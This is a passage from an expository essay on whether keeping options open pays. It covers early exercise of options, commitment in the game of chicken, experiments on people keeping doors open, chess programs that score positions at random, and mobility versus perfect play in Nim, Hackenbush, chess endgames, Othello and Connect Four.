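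The answer is the opposite for a put with a strike of 100. It will be worth 28 if the share rises and 52 if the share falls, so keeping it is worth (0.625 × 28 + 0.375 × 52) / 1.05 = 35.24 today. Exercising it now yields 40, so the holder should exercise it, even though that leaves no later choice.

Two effects explain the difference. A holder who waits can still decline to trade, which is worth something if the trade might become a bad one. Waiting also delays payment of the strike. This helps the holder of a call, who can earn interest on the strike before paying it, but hurts the holder of a put, who receives the strike. The table includes a third case, a put with a strike of 70.

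| | Call, strike 50 | Put, strike 70 | Put, strike 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if exercised now | 10.00 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| Value of being able to decline later | +0.71 | +1.19 | 0 |
| Effect of interest | +2.38 | −3.33 | −4.76 |
| Value if kept | 13.10 | 7.86 | 35.24 |

For the call, both effects make waiting better. For the same reasons, the holder of any call on a share that pays no dividends never gains by exercising early, as long as interest rates aren't negative. For the put with a strike of 100, the right to decline is worthless because the share will cost less than 100 either way.

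For the put with a strike of 70, waiting does preserve a useful choice, because the holder would rather keep the share than sell it for 70 if it rises to 72. But this possibility is worth 1.19 and the interest lost by waiting is 3.33, so the holder should still exercise now. In this market, the break-even strike for a put is 66.67. You can't find that threshold by counting options, because at any strike a holder who waits has two choices next period and one who exercises has none.

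The economists Dixit and Pindyck, whom the OECD chapter quotes, apply similar reasoning to business investment. They count the lost option to wait as part of the cost of investing. On this view, an investor needs a larger expected gain before investing, but a large enough gain still justifies giving up the option.

### Fewer options against other agents

An agent can also gain by destroying one of its own options, even if nobody pays it to, when other agents will react. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must either swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

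| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will go straight. If neither can influence the other, one equilibrium is for each to swerve with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

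Now suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the second is watching. The first driver can only go straight, so the second has to choose between 2 for swerving and 0 for crashing. The second driver swerves and the first gets 4. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the study of bargaining and conflict. A chess player forced to make a damaging move has the opposite problem, since the option to pass would help.

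The result on free options still holds, because it assumes everyone else's behaviour is fixed. If the second driver were going to swerve anyway, the first could have kept the wheel and still gone straight. Throwing the wheel away helps only if the second driver sees it happen, believes it and can still swerve. If both drivers throw their wheels away at once, they crash. A driver who sees the other do it first should keep their own wheel and swerve, because swerving is worth 2 and crashing is worth 0.

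A player can therefore give up an option and gain power. The first driver has fewer moves left but much more control over how the game ends. An observer who expected a capable driver to keep both moves available would not have predicted that the driver would give up the steering wheel, but might have been right that the driver wanted control.

People sometimes also want to limit their own future choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to allow for people who sometimes prefer commitment. A dieter who expects to give in to temptation may choose a restaurant with no cake on the menu. This violates Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse.

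### Paying too much to keep doors open

Experiments suggest that people often hold on to options for longer than they should. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had volunteers play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room earned a small random sum of money, and a click on another door moved the player to that room but earned nothing. In one version, all the doors stayed available. In the other, a door shrank with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

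In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid an average of 3 cents per click. The most profitable strategy was to enter one room and stay there. When the doors were permanent, players switched rooms 7.47 times on average and gave up 8% of what they could have earned by staying put. When doors could vanish, they switched 16.70 times and gave up 14%. Shin and Ariely point out that these losses alone don't prove the players made a mistake, because they didn't know the rooms were equally good and had to explore to find out.

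They therefore ran a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each. Some players had a full practice game first, and others learned in advance that the three averages were identical. Neither kind of information significantly reduced the effect of the threat. Players whose doors could vanish kept visiting their least-used room until about the 27th click, compared with the tenth for players with permanent doors. They were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which uses three clicks and yields one payment and very little information.

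Charging for each switch didn't remove the effect either. In a third experiment with 86 people, some players paid 3 cents per switch in addition to losing a click. Across players who paid the fee and those who didn't, the average was 13.26 switches when doors could vanish and 5.36 when they couldn't.

The last experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or disliked losing things. Shin and Ariely divided 91 people into five groups and made one room better than the others. Three groups could restore a vanished door at any time, for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When restoring a door is free, players lose nothing when it vanishes, so a player who wants only flexibility should act as if the doors were permanent. Players with free restoration switched rooms 10.38 times on average, closer to the 12.76 of players whose doors vanished for good than to the 6.06 of players with permanent doors. Shin and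 Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was the stronger motive, but with about 18 people per group, that conclusion is less secure than the basic effect.

Later studies reproduced that effect and found limits to it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When the doors could vanish and all the rooms averaged the same number of points, players typically still had four to six doors at the end. When some rooms averaged 5 points and others 3 or 1, players kept only one to three doors. People may find it easier to abandon options they can see are worse.

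Beliefs about future payoffs also matter. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) had 63 students play a version set in three casinos. In a casino that supposedly had stable payoffs, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger in a casino where, according to rumour, each machine paid less the longer someone played it. The rumour was false, but anyone who believed it had a good reason to keep an alternative available.

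Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, had 700 people online choose repeatedly among six options, whose payoffs drifted for most participants. They compared these people with a learning model that chose much as people did when options were permanent. When neglected options could vanish, people typically finished with three or four, whereas the model kept one or two and chose high-paying options more often. The model doesn't calculate perfect play, so it can't show exactly how many options a player should have kept. Navarro and colleagues also suggest that keeping extra options may be a sensible hedge for people who know they can't plan far ahead.

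## Chess programs that score positions at random

A typical chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backwards through the moves, choosing the highest-scoring move at its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. This procedure is called minimax search, and a single move by either side is called a ply. The evaluation function usually counts pieces and other features of good positions. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced it with random numbers, which comes close to giving the program a random goal in a real game.

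A chess program that scores positions at random also plays at random if it searches only one ply ahead, because each move leads to exactly one position and every position is equally likely to get the highest score. With deeper searches, the program played much better than chance.

### The matches

A program that looks ahead has an advantage unrelated to random scores, because it can detect upcoming checkmates. Beal and Smith therefore gave its opponent an equally deep search, which detected the same checkmates but scored every unfinished position as zero. Unless the search reached the end of the game, the opponent's moves usually all tied at zero and it picked one at random. The programs differed only in whether random numbers were applied to the positions at the end of the search or to the choice of move at the beginning.

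Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, reprinted the paper with its full results. The programs played 1,000 games at each depth up to four ply and 200 at five ply. The random-scoring program won 953 games and lost 32 at four ply, and won all 200 at five ply. Beal and Smith stopped games after 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material. This affected fewer than 5% of games at two ply or more, and the leading side was usually at least five pawns ahead.

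They then added random numbers to a program that already counted material. Its evaluation was 1,000 times the material balance plus a random number from 0 to 999, so the random number affected only the choice between positions with equal material. The opponent used the material balance alone and broke ties at random. In another version, both programs followed sequences of captures to the end before counting material. The table shows the percentage of points scored by the program with random numbers, counting a draw as half a point.

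| Search depth | Random numbers only | Material plus random | Material after captures plus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 ply | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 ply | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 ply | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 ply | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

Random numbers helped in all three versions once the search went beyond one ply, but the benefit didn't grow steadily. Beal and Smith attribute the fall from 82.2% to 63.7% to a known weakness of fixed-depth searches, whose material count swings depending on which side moves last. For example, a search that stops just after a capture misses the recapture.

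Both programs in every match searched to the same depth, so the matches don't directly show that a deep random-scoring program beats a shallow one. Beal and Smith describe the programs that used only random numbers as extremely weak compared with a program using even very simple chess knowledge.

### Why random scores favour mobility

Suppose White is choosing between two moves, a and b. After a, Black has two replies, and White has three moves after each. After b, Black has three replies, and White has two moves after each. Each first move can therefore lead to six final positions. Each final position gets an independent random score between 0 and 1.

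White will pick the highest score available at the last step. The highest of three scores is below x with probability x³, and the highest of two is below x with probability x². Black will pick the reply that leaves White with the lower maximum, so a is worth more than x only if both replies leave White a score above x. This gives

P(a is worth more than x) = (1 − x³)²  
P(b is worth more than x) = (1 − x²)³.

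Averaged over all possible scores, move a is worth 0.64 and move b is worth 0.46. White's search chooses a about 75% of the time. Six positions are reachable after either move, so the difference comes from who gets to choose among them. Extra choices raise the maximum when White has them and lower the minimum when Black does.

A two-ply search of the same position stops after Black's reply, so the only difference between the moves is that *a* leaves Black two replies and *b* leaves three. White avoids the move that can lead to the lowest of the five scores. That move is *b* three times in five, so the search chooses *a* 60% of the time. Searching one ply further raises this figure because White's own choices also count.

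The average value of a move is a two-player measure similar to POWER, which averages the best an agent can do over many random rewards. But the program has no lasting goal. It draws new numbers each time it searches, so it may aim for one position on this turn and a quite different one on the next. Its bias towards having more moves than the opponent stays the same from turn to turn.

That bias explains why the program's moves aren't random. To explain why they are also good, Beal and Smith propose that positions with more available moves tend to contain more winning moves. They expect this to hold in most games, though they think exceptions could be found. This is an inference from how the search works, since they report scores and game lengths, not counts of legal moves.

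Replying to a reader's question in *An Answer*, Beal (1994) predicted the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play, with a qualification for Go. Both Go players choose from roughly the same shrinking set of empty points, so neither can gain much advantage in mobility. Beal thought random scores might still help if the evaluation also included captured stones, but hadn't tried it.

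Beal also suggested that random scoring might do better than counting legal moves at the end of the search when the search is very deep. The count leaves out how many choices the players had on the way there, whereas the result of random scoring depends on the number of choices at every level.

### When one move dominates another

*A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (Levene and Fenner, 1995) showed that a two-ply random search plays better than a one-ply search if a move is better the more it restricts the opponent. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) extended the analysis to any depth. In the 2001 paper, one move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer. The example of a and b above comes from that paper. Move a dominates b because Black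 has two replies instead of three, and White then has three moves instead of two.

The domination theorem states that random scoring is at least as likely to choose a dominating move as the move it dominates. If the number of choices differs at any level, the dominating move is strictly more likely to be chosen. The proof changes the number of choices at one level at a time and shows that each change in the player's favour raises the move's chance of being chosen.

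The theorem assumes that after any given first move, all positions at the same level have equally many legal moves. Levene and Fenner regard this as a reasonable approximation, equivalent to averaging the number of moves at each level. But suppose one of Black's replies to a leaves White a single move and the other leaves five. White still has three moves on average, but the average value of a drops from 0.64 to 0.48, because Black will often choose the reply that leaves White no choice. This kind of unevenness is common in chess, where a check may leave only one or two legal moves.

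The theorem also doesn't cover cases where neither move dominates. Levene and Fenner change b so that Black has only one reply, after which White still has two moves. Now b restricts Black more, but a leaves White more choice. If every final position scores either 1 or 2 with equal probability, the search chooses a slightly more often. With three or more equally likely scores, it chooses b more often. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it chooses b 55% of the time.

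The better move also depends on how common high scores are, as in Tarsney's example of agents that are easy or hard to please. Suppose there are only two possible scores. If one position in ten gets the high score, White can secure it 19% of the time with b but only 7% of the time with a. If nine in ten get it, the chances are 99% with b and 99.8% with a. No count of moves can therefore identify the better move for every distribution of scores.

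Levene and Fenner do not give necessary and sufficient conditions for random scoring to favour one move over another. They conjecture that when many different scores are possible, the favoured move depends on the ratio of some product of the player's numbers of choices to a similar product for the opponent. The simplest version of that ratio is 3/2 for a and 2/1 for the changed b, which is consistent with the search favouring b.

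### Whether searching deeper helps

A move that looks better at one depth may look worse at the next. Suppose again that a leaves Black two replies and b leaves three, so that a two-ply search chooses a 60% of the time. If White then has one move after each reply to a but three after each reply to b, a three-ply search chooses a 21% of the time. The random scores contain no information about which move is actually better, so this change could improve White's play or worsen it.

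Levene and Fenner therefore need several added assumptions to show that deeper search helps:

- Every move is either good or bad.
- At the deeper levels, good moves leave the player far more choices than bad moves do, and bad moves leave the opponent far more choices than good moves do.
- The range of possible scores is large enough.
- The deeper search goes at least two ply further.

Under these conditions, the program that searches deeper wins more than half of the games that don't end in a draw. Unlike Beal and Smith, Levene and Fenner also score finished games at random, so the deeper program gains no advantage from seeing a checkmate first. But the second assumption already links good moves to mobility. The proof shows how a search can exploit that link but doesn't establish that the link exists, which requires evidence from each game.

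Even with a sensible evaluation function, theorists once had trouble explaining why deeper search helps. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, recalls that the first mathematical models, including Beal's own, predicted that deeper search would make evaluations slightly less reliable. Those models gave every position the same number of moves and treated the values of neighbouring positions as unrelated. Deeper search helped in Beal's later model, which made neighbouring positions more likely to have the same value. Levene and Fenner suspect that the uniform number of moves was also part of the problem. In a completely uniform tree, random scoring is equally likely to choose any move, so it can't produce the effect that Beal and Smith found.

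### Mobility and winning in human games

Evidence linking mobility to winning at chess is older than the random-number experiments. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater studied master games in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950). In 78 games won by move 40, the winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and their advantage grew as the game went on.

Slater then took 380 games in which neither player had won material by move 20. He measured White's advantage in mobility, M, on a scale from −1 to 1, and counted a White win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The average result was close to

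0.086 + 1.658 × M.

An advantage of 0.1 on this scale therefore corresponded to an average result of about 0.25. That is nearly as much as an extra pawn, which Slater put at 0.27 for White at the same stage.

Mobility was still a poor guide to individual games. Slater gave a prediction one error point for confusing a draw with a decisive result and, judging by the figures, two for confusing a win with a loss. Random guessing gave 89 error points per hundred games. Ranking games by mobility at move 20 reduced this to 63, and ranking them by mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater called the efficiency "rather low", but pointed out that players often lose or draw positions they should have won.

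According to Levene and Fenner, Hartmann later found that the number of choices a player had per move in grandmaster games correlated strongly with the proportion of games won. Hartmann built on Slater's work and on that of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. These studies summarised individual moves, so they didn't directly test whether players who keep a mobility advantage for several consecutive moves are more likely to win.

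The correlation between mobility and winning has several possible causes. Stronger players may get more mobile positions and also win more often for other reasons, such as seeing tactics their opponents miss. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* (1987) accepts that mobility goes with good positions and winning but disputes that it is fundamental. The random-number matches avoid the problem of differing skill because the two programs were otherwise identical.

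Slater thought the link had a simple explanation, since checkmate always leaves the opponent with no legal moves. But so does stalemate, which is a draw. Slater nevertheless speculated that an advantage in mobility might be the key to many other contests, "from draughts to war".

### Mobility as a training signal in other games

*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) tests ways of scoring finished games to train programs on nine board games. Each program played against itself for 48 hours while a neural network learned to evaluate positions. The usual score is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the mobility version, a win is worth the player's average number of available moves per turn divided by the opponent's. A loss is worth minus the opponent's average divided by the player's. Any win counts for more than any loss, and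 wins with a larger mobility advantage count for more than other wins.

Cohen-Solal repeated the training 48 times and had the resulting programs play one another. The table gives each signal's share of wins against all the others in the seven games where the mobility signal was tested. The last column shows the best of the remaining signals, which rewarded outcomes such as a high final score or a quick win.

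| Game | Win or loss only | Mobility | Best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 55.6% | 68.9% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 49.0% | 67.9% |
| Clobber | 43.7% | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| Breakthrough | 39.0% | 43.9% | 69.5% |
| Lines of Action | 50.9% | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Santorini | 42.7% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Othello | 49.8% | 18.5% | 70.6% |

The mobility signal clearly beat the plain signal in five games, and the difference in Santorini was within the margin of error. Across the seven games, mobility averaged 45.4% and the plain signal 42.3%, but mobility was the best signal only in Clobber. Clobber players capture by moving onto a neighbouring enemy piece, and whoever makes the last move wins, so the goal itself is to have moves left when the opponent has none. Amazons has the same goal, but the final score was a much better signal there.

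Cohen-Solal excluded Hex and Outer Open Gomoku because the signal is of no interest in those games. Both players place stones on empty cells, so they have almost the same number of moves, as in Beal's example of Go.

Othello is the surprising case, because restricting the opponent's moves is a well-known midgame strategy, as Levene and Fenner point out. Cohen-Solal gives no reason for the poor result. The signal may overvalue mobility when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one position gives a 40% chance of winning with twice the opponent's mobility, and another gives a 70% chance with equal mobility. The first is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 on average and the second 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a program trained on this signal may choose the position it is more likely to lose.

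Random scoring has no such signal to learn from, and it would favour mobility even if the goal were reversed. If the rules of Clobber changed so that the first player unable to move won, a random-scoring program would still choose moves that left it more choices than its opponent until its search reached the end of the game. This bias probably helps the program under the ordinary rules, but it would probably make it lose under the reversed ones.

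## Mobility and perfect play in solved games

Programs that score positions at random favour mobility, and solved games can show whether perfect play does too. In some games the number of available moves does not indicate who is winning, while in others a player wins by having a move left when the opponent has none.

### What a fair test needs

Chess endings suit such a test well. By working backwards from checkmate, programmers have built endgame tablebases that give the result of every position with up to seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1*, which announced tables for some eight-piece positions, puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴. A researcher could sample positions, find the move in each that keeps the most options open, and look up whether it is optimal.

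The researcher would first have to decide whose options to count. A player can try to maximize their own moves, minimize the opponent's, or maximize the difference, and these aims can require different moves. The researcher would also have to decide how far ahead to count. In *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, Silver (2022) describes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black could force checkmate in 370 moves, but only by starting with one particular rook move. Counting the options available a few moves later is unlikely to reveal a difference that takes hundreds of moves to matter.

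Many positions have several best moves, so the test also needs a definition of a mistake. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines an error as a move that worsens the result under perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller used this standard in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022) to test the chess program Leela Chess Zero on endings with three and four pieces. They accepted any winning move in a won position, however slow, and left out positions where every move led to the same result.

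A high score on such a test can still mean very little. In endings with a queen on each side, one version of the program kept the correct result in about 91% of positions without looking ahead, even though it had received only 60 updates after starting from random play. A mobility rule that scored 90% would therefore not be impressive. The right comparison is with a player who picks legal moves at random in the same positions.

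No published study appears to run this test on mobility. Haque and colleagues tested a chess program, while the earlier work on human games and random-scoring programs compared mobility with the results of games between imperfect players. The evidence on perfect play comes from individual positions and from games simple enough to analyse by hand.

### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A heap of n objects offers n different moves, so the number of legal moves equals the total number of objects left. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 objects, there are 12 legal moves. Both players choose from the same moves, so neither can have more mobility than the other. A player can only decide how many moves remain after their turn.

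Charles Bouton published the winning method for Nim in 1901. The player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two, so 3 is 2 + 1, 4 is 4, and 5 is 4 + 1. A position is balanced if every power of two appears an even number of times. Any move from a balanced position upsets the balance, and every unbalanced position has a move that restores it. An empty table is balanced, so a player who restores the balance on every turn will take the last object.

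With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the 4 and the 1 each appear twice but the 2 appears only once. The only move that restores the balance is taking two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. The table compares this move with four of the 11 losing moves. The third column counts every position that could still arise, including the current one.

| Heaps left | Legal moves left | Positions still possible | Opponent's winning reply |
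|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | 10 | 60 | none |
| 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 90 | leave 1, 4, 5 |
| 3, 3, 5 | 11 | 96 | leave 3, 3 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 11 | 100 | leave 4, 4 |
| 3, 4 | 7 | 20 | leave 3, 3 |

The three moves that take a single object leave the most moves available, and all of them lose. Taking the whole heap of 5 leaves the opponent the fewest moves, and it also loses. The winning move leaves a number of moves between these two extremes.

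The same holds for other starting positions. Consider every position with three heaps of at most seven objects, allowing empty heaps, in which the player to move can win. Exactly one in seven of the legal moves wins, and the fraction is the same however many objects a move takes. For any two heaps, exactly one size of the third balances them, and across all these positions that size is equally likely to be any of the seven other than the third heap's current size. Knowing how much a move reduces the number of legal moves therefore gives no information about whether it wins.

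In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning first move is to leave 1, 4 and 5, whether taking the last object wins or loses. The best play differs between the two versions only when a player can move to a position where every heap has one object.

### Games in which running out of moves loses

Red-Blue Hackenbush begins with a drawing of red and blue lines connected to the ground. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns erasing one line of their own color. Any line that loses its connection to the ground also disappears. A player who has no line to erase on their turn loses.

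If the drawing consists of three separate blue lines and two separate red ones, Blue wins no matter who starts. The players use up their lines one at a time, and Red runs out first. In this simple case, comparing the players' numbers of legal moves correctly predicts the winner.

The count can fail badly once lines stand on top of each other. Suppose a single stalk has a blue line at the bottom and ten red lines above it. Red has ten legal moves and Blue has one, but Blue wins no matter who starts, because Blue can erase the bottom line, which removes all the red lines too.

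John Conway's theory of games gives each position a value that measures how many more spare moves Blue has than Red. Blue wins if the value is positive, Red wins if it is negative, and whoever has to move loses if it is zero. The values of separate parts of a drawing add up. A separate blue line is worth 1 and a separate red line −1. A blue line with a red one on top is worth 1/2, because two such stalks balance one separate red line. A stalk of blue, red and blue, from the bottom up, is worth 3/4. A blue line with ten red lines on top is worth only 1/1024, but that is enough for Blue to win.

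Now suppose it is Blue's turn and the drawing has a blue-red-blue stalk, a blue-red stalk and a separate red line. The drawing's value is 3/4 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/4.

| Line Blue erases | Blue's moves left | Red's moves left | Value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the three-line stalk | 2 | 3 | 0 | Blue |
| Bottom of the two-line stalk | 2 | 2 | −1/4 | Red |
| Bottom of the three-line stalk | 1 | 2 | −1/2 | Red |

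Blue gets the best difference in mobility by erasing the bottom line of the two-line stalk, which leaves both players with two moves. Red then erases the red line in the remaining stalk, which also removes the blue line above it. Each player has one line left and it is Blue's turn, so Blue runs out of moves first and loses. The winning move instead leaves Blue with fewer legal moves than Red.

Keeping as many spare moves as possible is therefore the right policy in Hackenbush, if we count only moves that the opponent can't destroy. But working out which moves those are requires solving the game. The policy is also right only because, under the rules, a player who runs out of moves loses.

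In Nine Men's Morris, players also lose if they can't move, or if they have only two stones left. They first place stones on a board with 24 points and then slide them to neighbouring points. A player who gets three in a row removes one of the opponent's stones. With the usual nine stones each, perfect play leads to a draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) also solves versions with other numbers of stones.

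With 11 or 12 stones each, the player who starts loses. Gévay and Danner suggest that this is because there is very little room to slide once all 22 or 24 stones are on the board, and the player who started has to slide first. Some people count a full board as a draw. Under that rule, the 12-stone game is a draw under perfect play, even though the players have the same moves available.

An extra stone can also make a player's position worse. With three stones each, the player who starts can force a win, but with four stones against three, the same player can only draw. This is probably because players with three stones may jump to any empty point, while those with four must slide. Here the player with less material has more mobility, and mobility is a better guide to the result than material.

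### Stalemate and zugzwang in chess

In chess, a player with no legal moves loses only if their king is under attack. Suppose Black has only a king, in the corner on a8, and White moves the queen to c7. The queen covers all three squares next to the black king but doesn't attack the king itself. Black has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

A small change to White's move can turn this draw into a win. Suppose White's king is on c6 and White's queen is on h7, with White to move. Moving the queen to b7 is checkmate, while moving it to c7 is stalemate. In both cases Black has no legal moves, and White would have 23 if White could move again, not counting capture of the king. White's mobility, Black's mobility and the difference between them are therefore the same after the winning move as after the drawing one.

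Stalemate can also mislead experts. Silver describes a composed puzzle that was supposed to end with Black capturing White's queen, producing an elegant stalemate. The composer overlooked that Black could leave the queen alone. The eight-piece tables show that two quiet rook moves win for Black.

A player is in zugzwang if having to move makes their result worse. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn behind it on e4, and Black has only a king, on e7. If it is Black's turn, all five of Black's legal moves lose, and if it is White's turn, all four of White's legal moves only draw. In either case, the player to move would do better if they could pass.

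A mobility count includes all of these harmful moves, but a single harmless one would be worth more than all of them. If White's pawn were still on e3, White could win by pushing it to e4, which would leave Black to move. The pawn move is valuable for the same reason as a spare move in Hackenbush, although White gives up that option by using it.

### Choosing among moves that keep the result

Tablebases often record how far away a win is, and Lichess describes three ways to measure that distance. Depth to mate is the number of moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion is the number of moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The third measure, DTZ50, is the number of moves until checkmate or until a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. It accounts for the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

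*DTM50*, a discussion on a chess programming forum (Schüle and Nordlandia, 2019), describes a position where following this last measure means giving away the queen. White has a king, a queen and two knights against a king and a blocked pawn. If White moves the king to b6, Black has only one legal reply, and White then gives checkmate. But White can instead move the queen to d8, where Black has to capture it. DTZ50 ranks this move higher because the capture resets the 50-move count immediately. White can still win with the two knights, but checkmate doesn't come until move 85. According to a page that Nordlandia quotes, the chess program Houdini 4 played the queen move when it used these tables.

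The king move and the queen move each leave Black with one legal reply, so Black's mobility doesn't distinguish them. After that reply, White has 34 legal moves if it moved the king and 11 if it moved the queen. Counting White's own options therefore favours the king move, which leads to the quicker checkmate. Whether this agrees with optimal play depends on the definition of optimal. Only the king move is optimal by depth to mate, the queen move is optimal by DTZ50, and both are optimal if only winning matters.

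The same issue arises in games where players can win by different margins. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, points out that Othello scored by who wins and Othello scored by the difference in discs are different games, which may have different optimal moves. Takizawa also uses a fixed rule to choose between equally good moves, because otherwise "the" optimal move wouldn't be well defined. Any such rule would affect a test of mobility. If a position has ten equally good moves and the database lists only one, a player who chooses another would be wrongly counted as making a mistake.

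Against a fallible opponent, the choice among optimal moves can greatly affect how often a perfect player wins. Gévay and Danner tested two perfect players of Nine Men's Morris against the same imperfect program. The first used an ordinary solution, which treats all draws as equal. The second preferred draws that seemed difficult for the opponent. Neither could lose from the starting position, but against the opponent's weakest setting the first won 17% of its games and the second won 57%. Against the strongest setting, they won 12% and 25%.

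A preference for keeping options open could therefore help a player choose among moves that all preserve the result, even if perfect play doesn't require it. This would have to be tested separately. Gévay and Danner tried a related idea, choosing optimal moves that left the opponent with as few optimal replies as possible, and it made no significant difference.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move has to pass. When neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

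*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof used solutions to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, a tiny fraction of all possible positions. It provides a strategy that never loses from the starting position, but it doesn't give the value of every legal move, so we can't use it to measure how often the most mobile move is best. Takizawa also notes that the program isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunder.

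Even White's first move in Othello shows the difficulty. Black's four possible opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, and White has three possible replies. Two of these leave Black with five legal moves and the third leaves Black with four. In Takizawa's example of a perfect game, White chooses one of the replies that leave five. White can't do better than a draw with the reply that leaves four, but it may also lead to a draw, and a proof of this kind doesn't have to show whether it does.

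Evidence from imperfect players suggests that mobility is very useful in the middle of the game. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* describes a game between Iago, a program from the early 1980s, and another program called The Moor. After 30 moves, The Moor had 32 discs and Iago had two. But The Moor had almost no choice of moves, and Iago kept leaving it with bad ones. Iago won 51 to 13. An earlier version of Iago had the same problem against the human champion Hiroshi Inoue, who made six moves in a row near the end while Iago had no legal moves.

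Counting discs is a poor guide in the middle of an Othello game, even though the player with the most discs at the end wins. Trying to have as few discs as possible doesn't work either. In one position, Black has seven discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, and both let White take a corner. Corners are valuable because a disc there can never be flipped.

The paper on Iago also explains that counting legal moves isn't enough, because a player may have many moves that are all bad. In one of Iago's games, seven of its 11 legal moves would have given up a corner immediately. Iago therefore weighted moves differently and also looked for features of the board that were likely to provide moves later, such as long walls of enemy discs next to empty squares. Near the end, players can often calculate the remaining moves exactly, and they start trying to gain discs instead of keeping moves available.

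Later programs used data to decide how much weight to give mobility. Buro's 1995 paper *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* used positions from about 60,000 games to estimate how 13 features relate to winning. Two of the features measure mobility, and the weights change as the board fills up. Buro also reports an experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, who evolved neural networks to play Othello. After the networks had evolved a mobility strategy, the best one won 70% of its games against a program that ignored mobility, even though the network looked one move ahead and the program looked three.

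These results show that mobility helps a player who can't calculate to the end of the game, but they don't show how often it identifies a best move. A researcher today could test this directly for the last part of the game by computing the value of every legal move in a large sample of positions with about 22 squares empty. Buro's program could already determine the result from such positions during an ordinary game.

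### Parity in Connect Four and Dou Shou Qi

Connect Four players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold six each, and the first to get four in a row wins. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game independently in 1988 (Steele and Larremore, 2024). All seven first moves leave the opponent with seven replies, but they lead to different results under perfect play. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, draws by starting in either column next to it, and loses by starting in any of the outer four.

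In Connect Four, both players may use any column that isn't full, so mobility can never favour one of them. The result often depends on parity, here whether a row is odd or even, counting from the bottom. If the second player always answers in the column the first player has just used, the first player gets every square in the odd rows and the second player gets every square in the even rows. A threat is an empty square that would complete a line of four. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Connect Four / Intro to A.I. and Board Representation* explains that the first player generally wins if they have a threat in an odd row and the second player has one in an even row. If the rows are reversed and only one column is left, the game is a draw.

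A player can therefore have more ways to win and still be losing. *Expert Play in Connect-Four* gives an example in which the first player has two worthless threats, both on squares in the second row. Neither player can take one of those squares until someone fills the square below it, and the second player can refuse to do so until all the other columns are full. The first player then has to fill one of the lower squares, and the second player blocks the threat by taking the square above it.

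Parity also appears in Dou Shou Qi, a Chinese game played with animals of different strengths on a nine-by-seven board. A player wins by moving an animal into the opponent's den or by capturing all the opponent's animals. An animal can usually capture another of equal or lower strength. In *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, van Rijn and Vis (2016) solved every endgame with up to four animals.

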